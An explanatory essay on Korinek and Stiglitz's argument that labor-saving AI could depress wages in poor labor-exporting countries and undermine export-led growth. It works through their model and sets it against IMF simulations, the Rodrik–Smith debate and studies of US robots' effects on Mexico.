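# Korinek and Stiglitz on AI and export-led growth in developing countries

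## Export-led growth and the case that AI may end it

Export-led growth is economic development driven by selling goods abroad, starting with simple manufactured goods made by low-wage workers. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew rich on versions of this strategy in the second half of the twentieth century, and China later used it on a far larger scale. A poor country has little capital and few engineers, but it has many people who will work for low wages, and sewing shirts requires little else. Shoppers in rich countries buy the goods that people at home can't afford.

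In February 2021, the economists Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI may prevent countries that have not yet pursued export-led growth from doing so. Cheap labor is the main thing many of these countries can sell, and a technology that does the same work for less would lower the price of that labor. Korinek and Stiglitz think this outcome is plausible and harmful enough that economists should analyze it in advance, though they do not forecast it.

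### What exports did for East Asia

Korinek and Stiglitz credit export manufacturing with bringing jobs, learning, foreign exchange and tax revenue all at once. Factories hired people who were leaving the land. Foreign exchange matters because a poor country can rarely pay for imported machines or fuel in its own currency. If it exports nothing, it has to borrow dollars or receive them as aid. South Korea was in that position in the 1950s. The trade economist Douglas Irwin reports in *From Hermit Kingdom to Miracle on the Han* (2025) that American aid paid for about 70 percent of the country's imports between 1953 and 1961.

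Greenwald and Stiglitz (2006) explain in *Helping Infant Economies Grow* that the learning and the tax revenue both come from the kind of firm that manufacturing creates. Factories tend to be large, long-lived and close together, while farms are small and scattered. A large firm has more reason to pay for an improvement because it can apply it to more output, and it keeps its know-how when one person leaves. It is also easier for the tax office to find. Taxes on industry then pay for schools and for research that farmers could not fund themselves, and workers carry what they have learned into other trades.

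Greenwald and Stiglitz built a small model of this idea. A rich country and a poor one can each produce industrial goods and farm goods, using only labor. Each country's productivity growth depends on industry's share of its output and is zero without industry. Productivity gains in industry spill over fully into farming. Under free trade, the poor country specializes in farming, where its relative costs are lower. At first it captures all the gains from trade, but it then stagnates while the rich country keeps growing. If the poor country shuts out industrial imports, it immediately pays more for industrial goods, but its productivity starts to rise and it eventually becomes better off than it would have been under free trade. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how fast industry raises productivity and how heavily people discount the future.

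The result follows almost directly from the assumption that progress starts in industry. Greenwald and Stiglitz defend that assumption with reasoning and with examples of protected economies that grew fast, which is suggestive but falls well short of a test. The model does make precise the distinction between static and dynamic comparative advantage, which the 2021 paper relies on. A country's comparative advantage is what it produces at a lower relative cost than others. Its static comparative advantage is what it does relatively well today, and its dynamic comparative advantage is what it can learn to do.

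### South Korea and the rice

East Asian countries started from their static advantage in cheap, mostly unskilled labor and then moved to products that were harder to make and earned more per worker. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of South Korea. They write that half a century ago the country was told its comparative advantage lay in growing rice. It rejected the advice, reasoning that no one ever got rich by growing rice, and used industrial policy (state support for chosen kinds of production) to build up manufacturing. By Irwin's figures, exports rose from 0.7 percent of GDP in 1959 to nearly 10 percent a decade later and 20 percent by the early 1970s. Stiglitz used the example again with the economist Dani Rodrik in *A New Growth Strategy for Developing Nations* (2024), where they note that Korea clearly had no comparative advantage in chips in 1960.

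Korinek and Stiglitz name no adviser and cite no source for the rice story. Greenwald and Stiglitz attribute the advice to critics of industrial protection, who "argued, in effect", for it, so it looks more like a paraphrase of trade theory than a record of what anyone told the South Korean government. Korinek and Stiglitz later expanded their paper with Martin Schindler of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In that version, *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* (2021), the three wrote only that many people saw South Korea as having an advantage in agriculture.

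Irwin's history also suggests that American officials pushed South Korea to export before its own government wanted to. They spent years pressing it to devalue the won, which was so overvalued that it priced Korean goods out of world markets and left the country dependent on aid. Korean governments mostly resisted. Park Chung-Hee, who took power in a coup in 1961, first tried to build capital-intensive industry. He committed to exports only in 1964, after crop failures had weakened his government and Washington had withheld aid. Someone may still have recommended growing rice, but much of the foreign advice was to export more.

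Economists also disagree about how much credit the state deserves for the export boom in South Korea and Taiwan. Rodrik (1995) sets out the orthodox account, in which both economies adopted sensible policies, exports took off in the mid-1960s, and each specialized according to comparative advantage. Critics such as Alice Amsden and Robert Wade reply that both governments had clear industrial priorities and used subsidies and trade restrictions to pursue them. The argument about AI does not depend on who is right, because on either account the boom began with labor-intensive manufacturing, the stage Korinek and Stiglitz think later countries may have to do without.

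### From a shortage of factory jobs to a fall in the price of labor

Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the World Bank, had already said the model was in trouble. In *From manufacturing-led export growth to a twenty-first-century inclusive growth strategy* (2018), a working paper for the United Nations University's development institute, UNU-WIDER, he argued that manufacturing's share of world employment will decline, so factories cannot play the role they once did. Even if poor countries gain factory jobs, he wrote, there will not be enough for everyone who needs work, especially in Africa, where the population is growing fast.

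That argument does not depend on AI. In the 2021 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz add that poor countries may earn less from the labor they already sell. The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), a research organization in New York, released the paper on February 4, 2021. The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) in London published it two days later, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in the United States also issued it as a working paper. The IMF version, which followed in June, is an extended form of a book chapter, *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It presents the case for labor-saving progress in words and with charts of wages and inequality, while the February paper uses equations.

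Korinek and Stiglitz's core claim is that AI may be labor-saving for the world as a whole, meaning that employers would want less labor than before at the existing wage, so the wage would have to fall. An innovation that only reduces workers' share of a growing total does not count. If world demand for labor falls in this way, or only demand for unskilled labor, countries that export labor-intensive goods would get less for them. Their terms of trade, the price of their exports divided by the price of their imports, would worsen. Korinek and Stiglitz use a formal model to show that this loss can leave an entire country poorer, under conditions related to how much capital the world has per worker.

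They also worry that the jobs firms can outsource may be the ones machines can most easily take over. The February paper gives no reason for this, but Korinek and colleagues cite work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that middle-skilled jobs are exposed to both offshoring and automation because so many of their tasks are routine. Korinek and Stiglitz's other worry is reshoring, the return of production from a low-wage country to a rich one. If a highly automated plant needs few workers, low wages abroad are a weaker reason to build it far from its customers. They thought the Covid pandemic was speeding up reshoring.

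Korinek and Stiglitz qualify nearly all of these claims with "may", but they write without that qualifier that growth led solely by exports of labor-intensive manufactures "will no longer be available as a strategy of development." The word "solely" softens the claim, since factories could still be part of a broader plan like the one they propose. Even so, the claim is firmer than the rest of the paper supports, and other economists dispute it.

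### Winners in one country, losers in another

Economists have long answered worries about machines and jobs by arguing that new technology raises total output, so the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Korinek and Stiglitz accept this argument for a single country. They even think the compensation could cost fairly little to arrange, because much of what the winners gain is a windfall. When automation raises the return on capital, the owners of capital have done nothing extra to earn it, so a government can tax these gains without discouraging much useful activity. But governments may not do so. Korinek and Stiglitz note that in the United States most of the growth of the past half-century went to people at the top.

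Taxing the winners to compensate the losers fails when they live in different countries. If a garment worker in a poor country loses income because of software and machines that people in a rich country own, the worker's government cannot tax those owners. No world authority exists to transfer the money, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that the political will would exist even if one did, since governments look after their own citizens first. The worker's government can use social policy to spread the national loss more fairly, but it has no national gain from which to pay compensation.

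Korinek and Stiglitz name China as the exception, because they think its economy has changed deeply enough for its comparative advantage to shift, so it may be among the winners. Korinek and colleagues call it a "notable exception" to the risk that poorer economies fall behind, because it is one of the leaders in AI. China's working-age population is also shrinking, so some of the workers whom machines replace can retire, while many African countries need a great many new jobs just to keep employment rates steady. The warning therefore applies mainly to countries whose chief asset is still cheap labor, especially those with young and growing populations.

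### Oil exporters and superstar countries

Korinek and Stiglitz apply the same reasoning to the many poor countries that depend on oil, metals or other natural resources. AI could let producers make more with fewer raw materials, for instance by running transport networks more efficiently. That would help the climate but hurt an oil exporter that uses its revenue to buy food. They say such a country would become resource-poor while keeping all the development problems it had when it was resource-rich. Exporters of rare earth metals might fare quite differently. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that data centers use a lot of electricity, but they expect demand for energy and natural resources to fall on balance. This is one of the weaker steps in the paper, and they offer no estimate for it.

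Their remaining channel concerns who collects the profits from AI. *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, a plain-language summary for INET, explains it with the example of a village cobbler. The best cobbler in a village can mend only a few more shoes than a rival, so both stay in business. If the best cobbler could produce unlimited shoes, every customer would switch. AI firms are closer to this second case, because software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy. A firm with more users also has more data to train its algorithms, which widens its lead over competitors. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest calling the resulting companies "super monopolies" rather than "superstar firms".

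AI research clusters in a few places, which may become "superstar countries" that receive most of the profits. This concentration also affects the learning that made the East Asian model work. Governments in rich countries paid for much of the basic research behind earlier technologies, and anyone could use the results, but private companies hold a large share of AI knowledge, along with the data. Some people have suggested that poor countries could sell their own data, but Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that this would replace the lost income, partly because future algorithms may need less data.

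### How sure the authors are

Korinek and Stiglitz wrote this nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, and they acknowledged how little anyone knew about AI's effects. They cited Robert Gordon, who holds that indoor toilets and electricity did more for living standards than recent inventions have. Others compare AI to the steam engine. A third group, going back to the mathematician John von Neumann, expects machines to improve themselves and bring progress beyond anything in history. Estimates of the share of jobs at risk from automation ranged from 9 percent to almost half. Korinek and Stiglitz did not try to choose among these views and estimates, and they pointed out that the share of jobs lost is a poor guide to what happens to incomes.

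Korinek and Stiglitz argue that even if the chance of significant labor-saving innovation were only 10 percent, it would still make sense to concentrate on that case, because the upheaval could be enormous, whereas societies absorb small shifts in income all the time. The INET summary compares this to buying fire insurance. The 10 percent figure is hypothetical, and they say explicitly that they do not regard extensive replacement of labor as a low-probability event. The IMF version makes the same argument without the figure.

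This argument is hard to fault as a case for research and preparation. Korinek and Stiglitz mainly use it to urge economists to direct their own work toward the scenarios that would do the most harm. Korinek and colleagues say in a footnote that they focus on the more adverse scenarios to help prepare policies, and "should they not materialize, so much the better." The argument is much less useful to a minister deciding whether to build an industrial park this year. A precaution is worth taking when it sacrifices little compared with the possible loss, and giving up on factories would sacrifice a great deal if cheap labor kept its value.

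## How labor-saving AI could make a whole country poorer

Korinek and Stiglitz make their case with a model small enough to work through by hand. The world consumes one finished good, and making it takes capital and raw labor. The poor country owns no capital. Its workers make labor-intensive parts, one part per unit of labor, and rich countries buy the parts and finish them with capital. World output is

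Y = K^α L^(1−α)

where K is the world's capital, L is its labor (rich countries have workers too) and α is a number between 0 and 1. This is the Cobb-Douglas production function, a textbook favorite because in competitive markets the owners of capital earn exactly the share α of output and workers earn 1 − α. Capital here is a broad category that includes the training of skilled workers.

The wage is then (1 − α)Y/L. The poor country sells only labor and buys only the finished good, so the wage is also its terms of trade. If the wage falls, the whole country's income falls.

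One can picture production as a long list of tasks, with machines doing a fraction α of them and people doing the rest. Automation is a rise in α, which happens when a new technology moves some tasks from people to machines.

### Two effects on the wage

Let k stand for K/L, the world's capital intensity. Output per worker is k^α, so the wage is (1 − α)k^α. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the proportional change in the wage, w, for a small rise in α:

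d ln w / dα = ln k − 1/(1 − α)

The first term is the productivity effect. When capital is plentiful relative to people, giving machines more of the work raises total output, so any given share of that output is worth more. The second term is the displacement effect, the loss to workers from having fewer tasks. This loss is larger when workers start with a smaller share.

Firms adopt the technology only if it raises output, which requires k to be above 1. For wages to rise as well, the productivity effect has to outweigh the displacement effect. Korinek and Stiglitz's Proposition 3 gives the dividing line. Automation is labor-saving, and makes the poor country worse off, if

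K/L < e^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0.3, the threshold is about 4.17. If k is between 1 and 4.17, firms want the technology but workers lose from it. The table shows the effects of raising α from 0.3 to 0.4 at two levels of world capital per worker.

| Capital per worker | Output per worker, before | Output per worker, after | Wage, before | Wage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
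| 6 | 1.71 | 2.05 | 1.20 | 1.23 |

In the first row, the world becomes nearly 12 percent richer, but the wage falls by about 4 percent, and a country whose only income is wages becomes poorer by the same percentage. In the second row, capital is abundant enough for the wage to rise.

The 3 and the 6 don't correspond to any number of dollars or machines. The new technology breaks even at k = 1 only because of the units chosen for capital and labor. Other units would move both thresholds but leave their ratio unchanged. In any units, wages fall if the world has more capital per worker than the break-even level but less than 4.17 times that level.

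This multiple depends heavily on α. In the example, raw labor earns 70 percent of world income, which is high for a model that counts skill as capital. If raw labor earned 40 percent, the multiple would be about 12, and many more innovations would hurt workers.

The formula also implies that an innovation does the most harm when it takes over many tasks while barely raising output. Workers lose the tasks either way, but a large cost saving partly compensates them.

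### Which countries lose

A country that owns some capital has a second source of income, and automation raises it. In the first row of the table, the return on each unit of capital goes up by about half. Proposition 4 gives the amount of capital per worker at which this gain just makes up for the lower wage. For a small innovation, country i loses if

K_i/L_i < k · [1 − (1 − α) ln k] / [1 + α ln k]

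With k = 3 and α = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.52, or roughly a sixth of the world average. For the full jump to α = 0.4, it is about 0.62. Many workers may still lose in a country above the threshold, but the country as a whole gains and could use that gain to compensate them. As world capital per worker approaches 4.17, the threshold falls to zero and no country loses.

Korinek and Stiglitz illustrate the danger with a country that exports textiles made by unskilled workers and imports its food. It has many people, little land and unproductive farms, and its workers live close to subsistence. When a new technology makes cloth more cheaply, textile wages fall, possibly below what it costs to stay alive. They describe this as a return to the Malthusian conditions of most of history, with much of the population going hungry. Better farming might help, but they question whether it could support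 people who used to live on imported food.

The story depends on a separate price for food, which the model lacks. If the same technological advances also made grain cheaper, the textile workers might eat as well as before. But if food prices don't fall, even a 4 percent pay cut is dangerous for a family with nothing to spare.

### When capital catches up

All these results assume that the world's capital stock is fixed. In fact it would grow, because a return on capital that has jumped by half gives people a strong reason to invest. On standard assumptions about saving, investment continues until the return falls back to its long-run level, which depends on people's patience, the growth rate and depreciation. Owners of capital then earn no more per unit than before, and the lasting gain goes to workers because labor is the only input in the model that nobody can accumulate.

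In the example, capital per worker rises from 3 to about 5.8, and the wage ends at 1.21, a quarter above its starting level of 0.97. A 12 percent increase in capital per worker is enough to restore the original wage. The poor country's income per worker still falls relative to the world average, from 70 percent to 60 percent, but that average is much higher than before.

*Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) similarly shows that under plausible assumptions new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage. Average wages rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data suggest they have. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in a model of low-skill and high-skill automation, also find that the productivity effect dominates in the long run because capital adjusts.

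For the loss to last, Korinek and Stiglitz need a third input that is scarce and that nobody can produce more of. They add land or natural resources, N, which earn a share γ of income:

Y = A K^α N^γ L^(1−α−γ)

Here A is the general level of productivity. Capital can still accumulate, but landowners may now collect the gains. Proposition 5 says that automation lowers wages permanently if

N/L < [(r/αA) · e^(γ(1−α)/(1−α−γ))]^(1/γ)

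where r is the long-run return on capital. In words, there has to be little enough land per worker.

Substituting in the long-run capital stock reduces the condition for a permanent loss to k < e^(γ/(1−α−γ)), compared with k < e^(1/(1−α−γ)) for a short-run loss. If α is 0.3 and land earns 10 percent of income, wages fall in the short run when capital per worker is below 5.3 times the break-even level, but the loss is permanent only when it is below 1.18 times that level. So land can make the loss permanent, but unless landowners receive a large share of world income, this happens only when automation is barely worth adopting.

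The third input could also be skilled labor, which is more worrying. Korinek and Stiglitz say that skilled workers could take all the gains and more, leaving unskilled workers permanently worse off. Caselli and Manning's result is for average wages, so it is little reassurance to a country whose workers are mostly unskilled. In the extreme case where machines can replace labor entirely, the wage depends on the return to capital, which ends up where it began, and owners of natural resources receive all the long-run gains.

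Workers could lose permanently even without a third input if the new technology raised the long-run interest rate, a possibility Korinek and Stiglitz allow for in a footnote. They also point out that one labor-saving innovation may lead to others, so capital would have to keep growing to catch up. More capital may also cause more automation. In Acemoglu's growth model in *Capital and Wages* (2024), wages always rise in the long run, but a higher saving rate can lower them at first and slow their growth afterwards.

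Much of the pessimism therefore depends on the time horizon and on the third input. With a single innovation and only capital and labor as inputs, the poor country is worse off for a while but ends up better off than before. Korinek and Stiglitz say that their two-factor results cover only the short run, though they don't estimate how long that is.

### How far to trust the model

The model has a single consumption good, so displaced workers have nothing else to make. In practice, many displaced workers in a poor country would start selling food or cutting hair. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) simulates a developing economy that imports AI as it gets cheaper. In the simulation, formal firms replace workers with AI, and those workers move into informal jobs. Demand shifts toward informal goods strongly enough to raise their relative price, which protects the real wage even as more people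 enter the sector.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, is less hopeful about local services. He models a country whose firms rent AI agents from abroad and whose workers will not work below a certain wage. Once pay has fallen to that floor, further displacement reduces the hours of paid work. Wider use of agents in local services then always lowers national income if foreign costs stay the same. For example, an accounting firm with only local clients sends part of its fees to a foreign supplier but earns no foreign exchange to cover that payment, whereas an exporter that uses agents can at least sell more abroad.

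The outcome therefore depends crucially on how much of the saving the supplier keeps. Using Brazil's national accounts as a reference, Levy Yeyati calculates that if suppliers capture more than about 15 percent of the saving in local services, more agent use there reduces value added at constant prices, however cheap the agents are to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66 percent. But when agents get cheaper, residents may be able to consume more even as national income falls, because local services cost less. A model with one good cannot separate the change in consumption from the change in income. The Brazilian accounts predate generative AI, and Levy Yeyati varies the bargaining shares because no one has observed them.

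Korinek and Stiglitz also assume that a unit of raw labor earns the same everywhere. Actual wages differ enormously between countries, and firms have less reason to automate where labor is cheap. In its *catchup growth technical note* (2026), the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving assumes that a poor economy automates along the same path as a rich one, but later. The lag depends on the gap in labor costs per unit of output and on how fast machines get cheaper. If labor per unit of output costs a tenth as much in the poor economy and the cost of machines halves every year, the note's formula gives a lag of a little over three years, assuming machines are equally easy to deploy in both places.

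That delay protects an accountant with local clients better than it protects a garment exporter. The exporter's price depends on the lowest price any producer in the world can offer, so automation in a rich country can cut wages in a poor country that has not automated.

The model also assumes that the innovation already exists. Firms choose whether to use it, but the model doesn't include the decision to invent it. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that as wages fall, inventors have less to gain from saving labor, which naturally slows this kind of innovation. They add that this effect fails once wages reach subsistence, or if employers hold pay above the market rate to get better work, because wages then stop falling. In a poor country the effect may be weak in any case, since most inventors respond to wages in rich countries.

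Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2021) model 17 regions, each of which adopts automation when it becomes profitable there. In their baseline, the effect on regional output is moderate, but inequality in output per person between regions grows a lot. So regions still diverge even when each can choose whether to automate, though a widening gap is a weaker result than a country becoming poorer in absolute terms.

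The biggest limitation is that Korinek and Stiglitz estimate nothing. They don't measure how much capital per worker the world has relative to the break-even level for AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could have in 2021. They prove that a whole country can lose and show under what conditions. They refer readers to a model built at the IMF for magnitudes.

### The IMF's robots

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, treat AI as a separate kind of capital called "robots", a term that includes software. Robots compete with workers, while ordinary capital such as buildings makes both more productive. In the basic version of the model, the rich and poor regions differ only in that the rich one is more productive overall. Alonso and colleagues set its income per person at 15 times the poor region's, the ratio between the United States and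 low-income countries. Robots initially earn 4 percent of the rich region's income. Then their productivity doubles in both regions.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms switch from workers to robots when wages rise relative to the cost of robots. At an elasticity of 1, the two regions gain equally. At 3, a region with ten times the wage uses a thousand times as many robots per worker, so better robots mostly help the region that is already rich. Its GDP per person eventually rises by about 39 percent, or about 23 percent in a version where robots replace only unskilled workers. The poor region gains much less in both cases.

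The poor region's GDP can also fall for a while. Investing in robots and buildings becomes so profitable in the rich region that savings flow there from the poor one, whose capital stock shrinks. At an elasticity of 3, wages drop in both regions, but further and for longer in the poor one. This loss differs from the one in Korinek and Stiglitz because households in the poor region earn interest on what they lend abroad, and in the basic model the new technology leaves both regions better off over time. Workers with no savings would benefit little from this, but the model leaves them out because it gives each region a single household that owns everything.

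Alonso and colleagues find a permanent fall in GDP only when they add a second good and two levels of skill to their model. In the rich region, 30 percent of workers are skilled, compared with 2 percent in the poor region. The poor region ends up making only the good that needs more unskilled labor, and better robots push down the price of that good. If robots replace unskilled workers easily enough, the worsening terms of trade discourage investment so much that the poor region's output falls permanently. This result is close to Korinek and Stiglitz's argument, with skill as the scarce third input, and it holds after capital has adjusted. In the version published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022) still present this result as a possibility.

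Alonso and colleagues warn that none of their one-sector results hold with a Cobb-Douglas function, the form that Korinek and Stiglitz use. The two papers are consistent because they change different things. Alonso and colleagues make robots more productive, which under Cobb-Douglas doesn't change any share of income. Korinek and Stiglitz change the shares directly, so their model includes displacement from the start.

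The IMF results therefore depend on how good the evidence on the elasticity is. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1 percent higher manufacturing wage was associated with about 1.65 percent more industrial robots per worker. For changes over time, the figure is about 3 if Iran, Argentina and Greece are excluded, but barely above 1, the value at which the divergence disappears, if they are included. Alonso and colleagues take these slopes as a rough estimate that the elasticity lies between 1.5 and 3, and say a rigorous estimate is beyond the scope of their paper. Three of them wrote in a blog post, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (2020), that the results "critically depend" on whether robots do replace workers.

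Both models may be too optimistic in one respect. Alonso and colleagues point out that in their model no good is better for growth than any other, and the same is true of Korinek and Stiglitz's. A country that stops making shirts loses income in these models, but it doesn't lose the chance to learn to make more difficult products. Much of the benefit East Asia got from factories came from that kind of learning.

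## Can poor countries still grow by exporting manufactures?

Few development economists have answered Korinek and Stiglitz directly. Most debate the wider claim that poor countries can no longer get rich by exporting factory goods, and much of what they say does not depend on AI. The closest to a direct reply is *Do poor countries need a new development strategy?* (2024), by the economics blogger Noah Smith, which the *Dhaka Tribune* republished. Smith responds to the essay Stiglitz wrote with Dani Rodrik and does not discuss the 2021 model.

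### Rodrik's doubts about factories

Rodrik agrees that this route to growth is closing, but AI is a small part of his explanation. His doubts go back to a 2015 paper on premature deindustrialization, in which manufacturing's share of jobs falls at a much lower income than it did in countries that industrialized earlier. In the passage Smith quotes from it, Rodrik puts most of the blame on trade. When poor countries opened their markets, those without a strong advantage in manufacturing began importing goods they had previously made. Asian exporters had that advantage and largely escaped the decline.

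At the time, Rodrik did not think automation was costing poor countries factory jobs. As Smith explains the argument, a poor country is small compared with the world market, so if machines make its factories more productive, it can sell the extra goods abroad and may even need more workers. That works for one country acting alone, but Korinek and Stiglitz worry about a technology that lowers the world price of what poor countries sell. A country can't avoid that by selling more.

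By 2024 Rodrik had added technology to his list of causes. He and Stiglitz wrote that manufacturing now needed more skill and capital and fewer workers. They also pointed to the rivalry between the United States and China, a shift in spending from goods to services, and climate change. In a later column for Social Europe, Rodrik describes becoming a skeptic "reluctantly", fifteen years after writing a column called "The Manufacturing Imperative". In the Social Europe column, he mentions AI only as a tool that might help small service businesses.

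Rodrik's main example is Mexico. Its manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since it joined a free-trade area with the United States and Canada in 1994, yet its productivity has been declining. A few advanced firms export to the world, while most people work in unproductive jobs with little connection to those firms. Rodrik expects African countries that copy East Asia to get the same result at best, because competing with China now takes skills and technology that poor countries lack.

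Rodrik says that manufacturing jobs and productivity used to rise together, in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but now move in opposite directions in Ethiopia, Bangladesh, India and even Vietnam. *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle* (2021), which he wrote with Xinshen Diao, Mia Ellis and Margaret McMillan, examines how this happens by following firms in Tanzania and Ethiopia over time. The larger firms became more productive but hired few people. Small firms did most of the hiring, and their productivity did not grow. The large firms also used far more capital per worker than one would expect where labor is so cheap. A plausible reason is that engineers design the machines for high-wage countries, and firms have to buy them anyway to meet world standards.

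In the 2021 model, a poor country suffers because its exports lose value. Rodrik's account raises a different problem, since Mexico's exports boomed and the country still grew slowly. On his account, factories could bring less growth than a government hoped for even if AI had no effect on export prices.

### How many jobs are left to win?

Amrit Amirapu and Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to India's government, think poor countries can still grow by exporting manufactures, though the opportunity is smaller than it was. World exports of low- and mid-skill manufactures came to about $5.3 trillion in 2023, and Brazil, China, South Korea, Taiwan and Mexico accounted for about two-thirds of that (Amirapu and Subramanian, 2025). Amirapu and Subramanian expect that over the next decade, rising wages and political hostility toward China will push these five economies into more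 advanced goods or away from exporting.

If low-income countries captured half of the markets the five left behind and also sold to China's own consumers, they could more than double their exports, to between $2 trillion and $2.5 trillion. Amirapu and Subramanian put the sales to Chinese consumers at half a trillion dollars or more. The increase in exports would create 50 to 60 million jobs, even if new technology had halved the number of jobs that exports create. Scaling down from China, which has about 150 million manufacturing workers in a population of 1.4 billion, Amirapu and Subramanian suggest that up to half a billion people could benefit.

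They don't say how much the five would have to give up, but a rough minimum can be worked out from their totals. Doubling exports to $2 trillion means adding $1 trillion. If half of that comes from Chinese consumers, the other half has to come from markets the five have left, and poor countries are assumed to win only half of those. So the five would have to give up about $1 trillion of exports in ten years, more than a quarter of what they sell now, which is a lot but not absurd.

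The assumption I'd press on hardest, if one is worried about automation, is that rising wages will drive China out.

 

A factory owner facing higher wages can also buy robots instead of moving production abroad. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), Asia accounted for 74 percent of new industrial robots in 2024, compared with 16 percent for Europe and 9 percent for the Americas. Asia's share includes Japan and South Korea as well as China, and the figures don't show which industries bought the robots. But if automation lets Chinese firms keep making cheap goods at high wages, China may never give up much of the market that Amirapu and Subramanian are counting on.

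Their allowance for technology also covers only part of what Korinek and Stiglitz fear. Halving the jobs per dollar of exports accounts for factories needing fewer workers, but not for a fall in the price of the goods themselves. If prices fell, exporters would have to ship more shirts to earn the same dollar, and they would pay less to the people who sew them.

Rodrik could accept the arithmetic and keep his conclusion. He estimates that the developing world has two billion workers, about 1.5 billion of them in jobs that need no degree and face no foreign competition. Sixty million new factory jobs would be 3 percent of all those workers. That understates the benefit, because the share would be higher in the poorest countries and factory wages support other local jobs. Still, the share is small enough that both sides can look at similar numbers and disagree about whether factories should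 be the center of a growth plan or one part of it.

### Smith's case for Bangladesh

Smith thinks Rodrik and Stiglitz are giving up on a strategy that works. He points out that in Rodrik's own 2015 results, manufacturing's share of jobs now peaks at 18.9 percent instead of 21.5 percent, a modest drop. Its share of output peaks at an income of about $29,000 per person in today's dollars, while South Asia's income is about $6,300. But Smith doesn't give the income at which manufacturing's share of jobs peaks, the figure that matters most to a country with millions of young people looking for work.

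Smith also separates growth from employment. In the United States in the 1990s, manufacturing's share of GDP rose slightly while its share of jobs fell. A poor country with highly automated factories could still earn export income, and the people who own and work in those factories would spend it locally. He concedes that such factories would teach fewer people how to work in a modern business, and that governments might have to redistribute a lot of the income.

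The argument depends on who owns the factories. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model the poor country owns no capital, so it would get little from an automated plant. Taxes could keep some of the profit at home, but Bangladesh taxed its garment makers very lightly, according to the Asian Development Bank report that Smith quotes.

Bangladesh is nonetheless Smith's best evidence. Its GDP per person has tripled since 1995 and manufacturing has grown as a share of the economy, largely because it makes clothes. In an earlier post, *Bangladesh is the new Asian Tiger*, Smith lists the country's main exports, and clothing makes up about 87 percent of the total. That is a success for the old strategy, but it also leaves the country heavily exposed to the automation of sewing.

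The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* ranks Vietnam fourth among developing countries, after China, Mexico and Malaysia, in exports of the goods used to build AI systems, such as chips and electronics. These goods grew from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025. So far, the AI boom has increased demand for Vietnam's exports.

The two examples count against any claim that poor countries can no longer grow by exporting manufactures. They don't refute Rodrik, who accepts that both countries have added factory workers but says that productivity has suffered. They also don't refute Korinek and Stiglitz's warning that AI could reverse gains exporters have already made, because past growth can't show that those gains will last.

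### What American robots did to Mexico

Automation in rich countries may reduce what poor countries sell, and the best-studied case is Mexico. Korinek and Stiglitz cite Faber (2020), *Robots and Reshoring*, as empirical support. Faber compares Mexican local labor markets between 1990 and 2015. He counts a town as highly exposed if, for example, many people there made car parts for export in 1990, and American carmakers relied heavily on Mexican parts and later installed many robots.

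An American industry might buy robots for reasons that also affect Mexico, such as a boom in car sales. Faber therefore uses robot adoption in other countries to predict adoption in the United States, and a general index of offshoring in place of actual imports from Mexico. With this method, the share of people with jobs grew 0.43 percentage points less in a Mexican area with average exposure than in an area with none. Nationally, that means about 270,000 fewer jobs, with the largest losses among machine operators with little education. Exports and the number of export plants fell by similar amounts.

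Faber calls this reshoring but notes that it may include factories that never moved to Mexico. The national total is also uncertain, because comparing one area with another misses anything that helps all of Mexico equally, such as extra spending by Americans whom robots have made richer.

Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019) also found lower exports in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, using Mexican export records from 2004 to 2014. One more American robot per thousand workers, about twice the actual increase over the period, reduced growth in exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. But they found no overall effect on wage employment. The two studies cover different years and measure exposure differently, so the loss of exports is better established than the loss of jobs.

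The results differ outside Mexico. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018), in *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, studied many countries and industries over two decades. They estimate that when a rich country has 10 percent more robots per worker in an industry, its imports from poorer countries in that industry rise by 6.1 percent. Robots let the rich country's firms expand and buy more foreign parts, so the productivity effect also raises demand for poorer countries' exports.

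The same 10 percent raises the rich country's exports to poorer countries by 11.8 percent, so its net imports from them fall by 5.7 percent. A Vietnamese plant that supplies parts may gain while a Kenyan plant that makes finished goods for Kenyans loses customers. Faber notes that the rise in imports disappears when the analysis covers only the United States, which helps reconcile the finding with the Mexican results. Hidalgo and Micco are more pessimistic. In *Computerization, Offshoring and Trade*, they studied six rich countries' imports from developing countries and found a decline in products from low-wage industries with routine tasks, where a newcomer would normally begin.

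In the newest study, *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production*, Boix, González-Rostani and Owen (2026) find that American robots lowered wages and employment in the Mexican regions most exposed to them. Those regions also had more homicides and drug-related violence, and gave more votes to left-wing populists. Boix and colleagues argue that workers who lose factory jobs in a country with a weak safety net are easier for criminal gangs to recruit.

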